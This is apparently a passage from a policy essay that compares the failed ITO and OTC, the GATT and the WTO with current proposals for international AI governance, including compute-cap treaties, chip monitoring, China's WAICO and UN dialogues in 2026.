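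President Eisenhower probably did not need to ask Congress to approve US membership in the Organization for Trade Cooperation (OTC), according to Time's *The Fight Over GATT*. His Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, called the request a matter of courtesy, and the administration hoped a vote would show the world that Congress wanted freer trade. Opponents compared the OTC to the ITO, called it socialism and warned that foreigners would set American tariffs. The main labour federations and the International Chamber of Commerce supported it.

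A House committee approved the bill in 1956. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, congressional leaders then kept it off the floor because they were unsure of a majority and feared that a defeat would damage foreign relations. Senator Walter George had told Dulles in May that he thought the OTC was an efficient way to do what the country had already agreed to, but that opposition was strong. At the GATT's meeting that autumn, its outgoing chairman, Dana Wilgress, warned that governments might set up other arrangements if the system was not made more permanent. Eisenhower promised in *Letter to Thomas J. Watson, Jr* (1956) to ask the next Congress again, but the United States never joined and the OTC never came into being.

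The OTC seriously weakens the argument that modest bodies succeed where ambitious ones fail. It had none of the charter's chapters on employment, cartels or investment, or the Havana concessions that had angered business, but it still stalled in the House, as the ITO had. The more important difference between the GATT and these two organisations was that the GATT could operate without a vote in Congress.

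### From the GATT to the WTO

By the 1980s the GATT's weak procedures were causing trouble for the United States, its most powerful member. Goldstein and Sykes describe a growing number of disputes that panels could not resolve, which led the United States to impose sanctions on its own judgement. American firms also wanted rules on services and intellectual property, which the GATT did not cover. Groups of members had signed side agreements on other subjects, so obligations varied from country to country.

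Governments responded with a much larger bargain. They made the Uruguay Round results a "single undertaking", so a country had to accept nearly all of the package or none of it. The major economies planned to leave the old GATT and join the WTO, so any country that stayed behind would lose its trading rights with them. A losing government could no longer block a ruling, but it could appeal to a new Appellate Body.

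*GATT Shows Progress in Congress* (Crow, 1994) reported that the House approved the package after the 1994 elections by 288 votes to 146, a wider margin than expected. The Senate approved it too. Several things had changed since the 1950s. Exporters and owners of intellectual property now had a great deal to gain, and the end of the Cold War had increased enthusiasm for open markets. Congress also had a "fast-track" procedure, created in 1974, that guaranteed trade bills a vote without amendments, so leaders could not leave this bill in committee, as they had with the ITO, or keep it off the floor, as they had with the OTC.

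The GATT took 47 years to grow into an organisation, the WTO, which was far more ambitious than the one that had failed in 1956. The WTO's treaty text was about seven times as long as the GATT's.

The WTO's members still decide most things by consensus, which has prevented new agreements on nearly every major issue. American officials objected that its Appellate Body was inventing obligations, especially in cases about duties on unfairly priced imports. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some of the body's judges. The first Trump administration blocked all appointments, and the Biden administration continued to do so. By September 2025, Goldstein and Sykes judged that the United States had effectively left the WTO without formally withdrawing, since it was ignoring its tariff commitments and the most-favoured-nation rule.

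They blame the WTO's rigidity and think the GATT's looser rules were wiser. Their account of American frustration is convincing, but their comparison with the GATT is less so. The GATT also worked by consensus, and it never had to deal with a state-directed economy as large as China's is now. The United States itself pushed for binding rulings because GATT panels were too easy to block. Now that the Appellate Body is out of action, a government that loses a case can keep the ruling from taking legal force by appealing, unless the two sides have agreed on another route.

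## Whether the lesson carries over to AI bodies

Published comparisons between AI bodies and the ITO seem to be very rare, and there may be none. Writers on AI governance refer more often to the GATT and the WTO. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes the GATT and the later agreements on services and intellectual property, but concludes that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems* includes the WTO in its review of past arrangements.

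The closest argument draws on a different failure, that of the campaign for a New World Information and Communication Order, which would have given developing countries more say over international media. Tech Policy Press' *Past debates over satellite broadcasting hold lessons for dialogues on AI* attributes that failure partly to the use of a single intergovernmental forum, which powerful opponents could capture or, failing that, destroy.

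None of the writers on AI discussed below makes the three-premise argument about the ITO. They favour or oppose a central body for other reasons, some of which the trade history supports better than others.

### The case against one central body

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked what the history of other international institutions suggests for AI. One of their worries was delay, since the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. AI talks could be slower still, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more about the technology than governments do.

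They also thought a central body might be brittle. The features that keep it stable can stop it from adapting, and a company that wants to influence it has only one place to lobby. It will probably also have to choose between doing without some states and settling for weak rules. Havana is a good example of this trade-off. American negotiators won over poorer countries by granting exceptions, which lost the charter the support of American businesses.

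Cihon and colleagues warned that the public failure of a flagship AI institution could ruin the chances of better proposals. The history of trade institutions partly supports this. Opponents of the Organization for Trade Cooperation used the ITO against it, but the ITO's failure did not stop Congress from accepting the WTO in 1994.

The same paper also gives reasons to centralise. A single organisation spares poorer states and civil-society groups the cost of attending many separate meetings. It can also keep agreements from working against each other. For years, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a central body could be better or worse than a patchwork, depending on its design. For now, they recommended monitoring whether the existing bodies were organising themselves. They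 cited the GATT as a case where separate agreements eventually merged, but only after decades of frequent inaction.

Other writers are cautious because they think a new body is out of reach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals, cites work by Roberts and others for the view that governments cannot create new agreements or institutions in the near future. On this view, governments should strengthen the existing regime complex, which includes the UN, the G7, technical standards bodies, national AI safety institutes and the international AI summits. This argument rests on present-day politics, so it would hold even if Congress had approved the ITO. Even if a treaty is unattainable, though, the existing bodies may still be inadequate.

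### Central bodies that grow in stages

Governments can also found a central body and give it powers gradually. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an international AI organisation that would begin as a place to debate policy and take on regulation later, if enough governments supported it. But in the paper's view, a body with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce decisions would regulate AI better.

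In Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, recommends a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties first and adds specific ones later through protocols. Huang points out that the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took many years to conclude, and that its members' conflicting interests often produce deadlock. With protocols, governments could add obligations as they came to agree on them.

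A framework convention, with separate agreements added in stages, might have helped the Havana Charter, because the United States could have accepted the tariff rules without the investment clauses that its firms disliked. But later stages can stall, as the Organization for Trade Cooperation did, so this approach suits problems that can wait.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the most serious AI problem cannot wait. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems until developers can build them safely.

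Their draft agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Runs above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used roughly four times as much. The agreement would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for this does not yet exist, and they include a plan for reaching the full agreement in stages. They mention the GATT as an example of an agreement that was later superseded.

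These proposals are very different, so the trade comparison may suit only some of them. Whether it suits a given proposal depends on how fast the problem is changing, who can block an agreement, how easily governments can check compliance, and what an agreement achieves if some countries stay out.

### Speed

High tariffs did harm every year, but governments could still cut them later, so they had time to let the GATT develop over decades. Scher and colleagues think delay is more dangerous for AI. As chips spread and more countries learn to make them, governments may lose the ability to monitor who is training which AI systems. AI systems that speed up AI research could also leave much less time to negotiate.

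The ITO's history supports this concern, since Congress received the charter four years after approving the IMF and the World Bank. A supporter of an ambitious AI treaty could cite the ITO as a reason to move quickly while governments are willing, which is almost the opposite of the usual lesson.

Cihon and colleagues' warning about slow central bodies still applies, because a treaty that takes eleven years to negotiate and bring into force could miss the same opportunity. But preparation may matter as much as an agreement's size, since the GATT's negotiators could copy from the draft charter. Scher and colleagues similarly say that measures should be ready for when leaders decide to act.

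### Sponsors who can also block

The United States was the ITO's main sponsor, and its refusal to join ended the organization. AI has two countries in this position, the United States and China. Scher and colleagues regard the participation of both as essential, and would make them the first members of the council that governs their proposed agreement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly suggests that rules may have to cover all countries, especially those whose companies are at the frontier.

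In this respect, agreement is harder to reach on AI than it was on trade. In 1945 the United States could make its loan to Britain conditional on British support for its trade proposals, but neither the United States nor China has that kind of leverage over the other. Giving both countries a privileged place on the council would at least avoid the ITO's planned rule of one vote per member.

Changing the ratification rule does less to solve the problem. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft treaty that would take effect sixty days after two states ratified it. But if those two countries had no leading AI developers, a limit on AI training that bound only them would achieve little more than the Havana Charter would have without the United States.

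Negotiators can also try to avoid a vote in the US Congress, as they did with the GATT. Cihon and colleagues describe how the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change relied on national pledges and contained few legal obligations, so that the president could join without the Senate. This made the agreement weaker for every country, and American membership still proved temporary.

For AI, this route would depend on what a president can do under existing law. The executive branch already has authority over export controls on chips, which Scher and colleagues include in their plan, but their bans on research would almost certainly need new legislation.

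Even an AI body with a limited mandate can be blocked, as the Organization for Trade Cooperation was. Canada and France proposed such a body, the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, in 2018. The United States blocked it at the G7 in 2019, and the negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

### Checking compliance

Tariffs are unusually easy to check. An exporter who is charged more than the agreed duty finds out at the border and can complain to a government that has an interest in pursuing the case. The GATT could therefore work without inspectors. By contrast, a company can train an AI model in a data centre without any foreign firm noticing.

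Scher and colleagues would check compliance by monitoring the hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a few suppliers. Governments would find existing chips using intelligence agencies, power-consumption data, inspections and whistleblowers, and would track new ones as they left the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips in those facilities.

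The GATT began with only meetings of its parties, but an agreement like this would need trained inspectors and technical staff from the start. It would not necessarily need a world organisation. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on frontier AI. In that treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on detailed verification between just the two of them. However, Russia later suspended its participation in New START, a successor agreement, and accused the United States of breaking it.

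Other AI agreements would need much less checking. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) requires states to report any departure from its standards. Huang credits this rule with the near-universal adoption of those standards. A similar rule could work for shared methods of testing AI models, because countries and companies gain from compatible results. Such a rule would be much less useful against a government that wanted to hide a training run.

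### What an agreement achieves if some countries stay out

Two countries that cut tariffs on each other's goods benefit even if nobody else joins, but a limit on dangerous AI may achieve very little if one capable country ignores it, because an accident there could harm everyone.

An example with invented numbers shows when this difference matters. Suppose there are ten countries, and each pair that agrees to cut tariffs produces one unit of benefit, for a maximum of 45. Suppose also that each country outside an AI agreement independently has a chance *p* of causing a worldwide disaster, and that countries inside it cause none. If *n* countries stay out, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

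| Countries that stay out | Benefit from tariff cuts | Chance of disaster if *p* is 10% | Chance of disaster if *p* is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 36 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 10 | 41% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 1 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0 | 65% | over 99.9% |

An AI agreement can start small, as the GATT did, if each country outside it is fairly unlikely to cause a disaster, because every country that joins then makes the world noticeably safer. If each outsider is very likely to cause a disaster, the agreement achieves almost nothing until the last country joins. People who disagree about starting small may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous a single outsider would be.

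The example leaves out time, which makes partial agreements look worse than they are. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both halted, without enforcement elsewhere, another country might take a couple of years to reach the same point. A two-year delay could be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, but it is much shorter than Scher and colleagues want.

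Members can also put countries that stay out at a disadvantage. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify whether countries meet international standards. To keep their certification, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. Outsiders would then have a commercial reason to join, much as countries joined the GATT for its lower tariffs. The pressure would be weakest on a country with a large home market and its own chips and models.

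Many AI agreements do not have this problem. Countries that share training courses, report incidents to each other or agree on technical standards gain something even if few others take part. The GATT is a reasonable model for this kind of work, but a poor one for a ban that depends on near-universal compliance.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. More countries signed later that month, including Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*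 (2026).

China's legislature ratified the agreement establishing WAICO on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify and that WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). The organisation was still being set up.

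WAICO has a broad purpose but appears to require little of its members. Sun and Zhou (2026), in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, list its priorities as helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries' needs with the resources of others, and supporting the UN's role in AI governance. They describe it as a platform for exchange and cooperation that will not place unnecessary limits on members' AI development. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a regional communications body to which several WAICO members belong, adds common technical standards and support for open-source software.

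The GATT started with firm rules and no organisation, while WAICO is starting with an organisation and few apparent restrictions. Its quick signing shows that governments can found a central body quickly if they give up little by joining. China has also ratified the agreement it sponsored, which the United States failed to do for the ITO. Because WAICO's main work is training and cooperation, it can be useful to its members even if other countries stay out.

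None of this makes WAICO a means of restraining dangerous AI development. The United States was not among the first 29 signatories, which came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe. Huang's proposal would give WAICO binding safety standards and the power to monitor compliance, but it currently has neither. If its members try to add such duties, they will face the problems of sponsorship and verification that they have so far avoided.

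### The United Nations and the United States

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, found little expectation of a treaty among attendees at that week's meetings. Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said binding global frameworks were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE said a treaty would be "difficult" to get before the next dialogue in 2027.

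Officials put more hope in technical standards. In March 2025, the telecommunications agency adopted a standard for testing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. Its partners launched a project in Geneva to build a testing system around the standard. This is close to the narrow approach for which the GATT is supposed to be a model, since countries can use a common test without first agreeing on what to ban. But whoever writes the test still gains influence, and Stokel-Walker reports that a Chinese state-backed academy leads the evaluation project.

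The UN also launched a commission on AI with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. It is meant to widen access to AI and build trust, but it cannot make rules. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is a member.

Stokel-Walker describes the United States as largely favouring market-led AI development. That position allows American companies to take part in standards work, and they were well represented on the new commission. It also makes the United States unlikely to sponsor a strict treaty for now, although the country could still block one by not joining.
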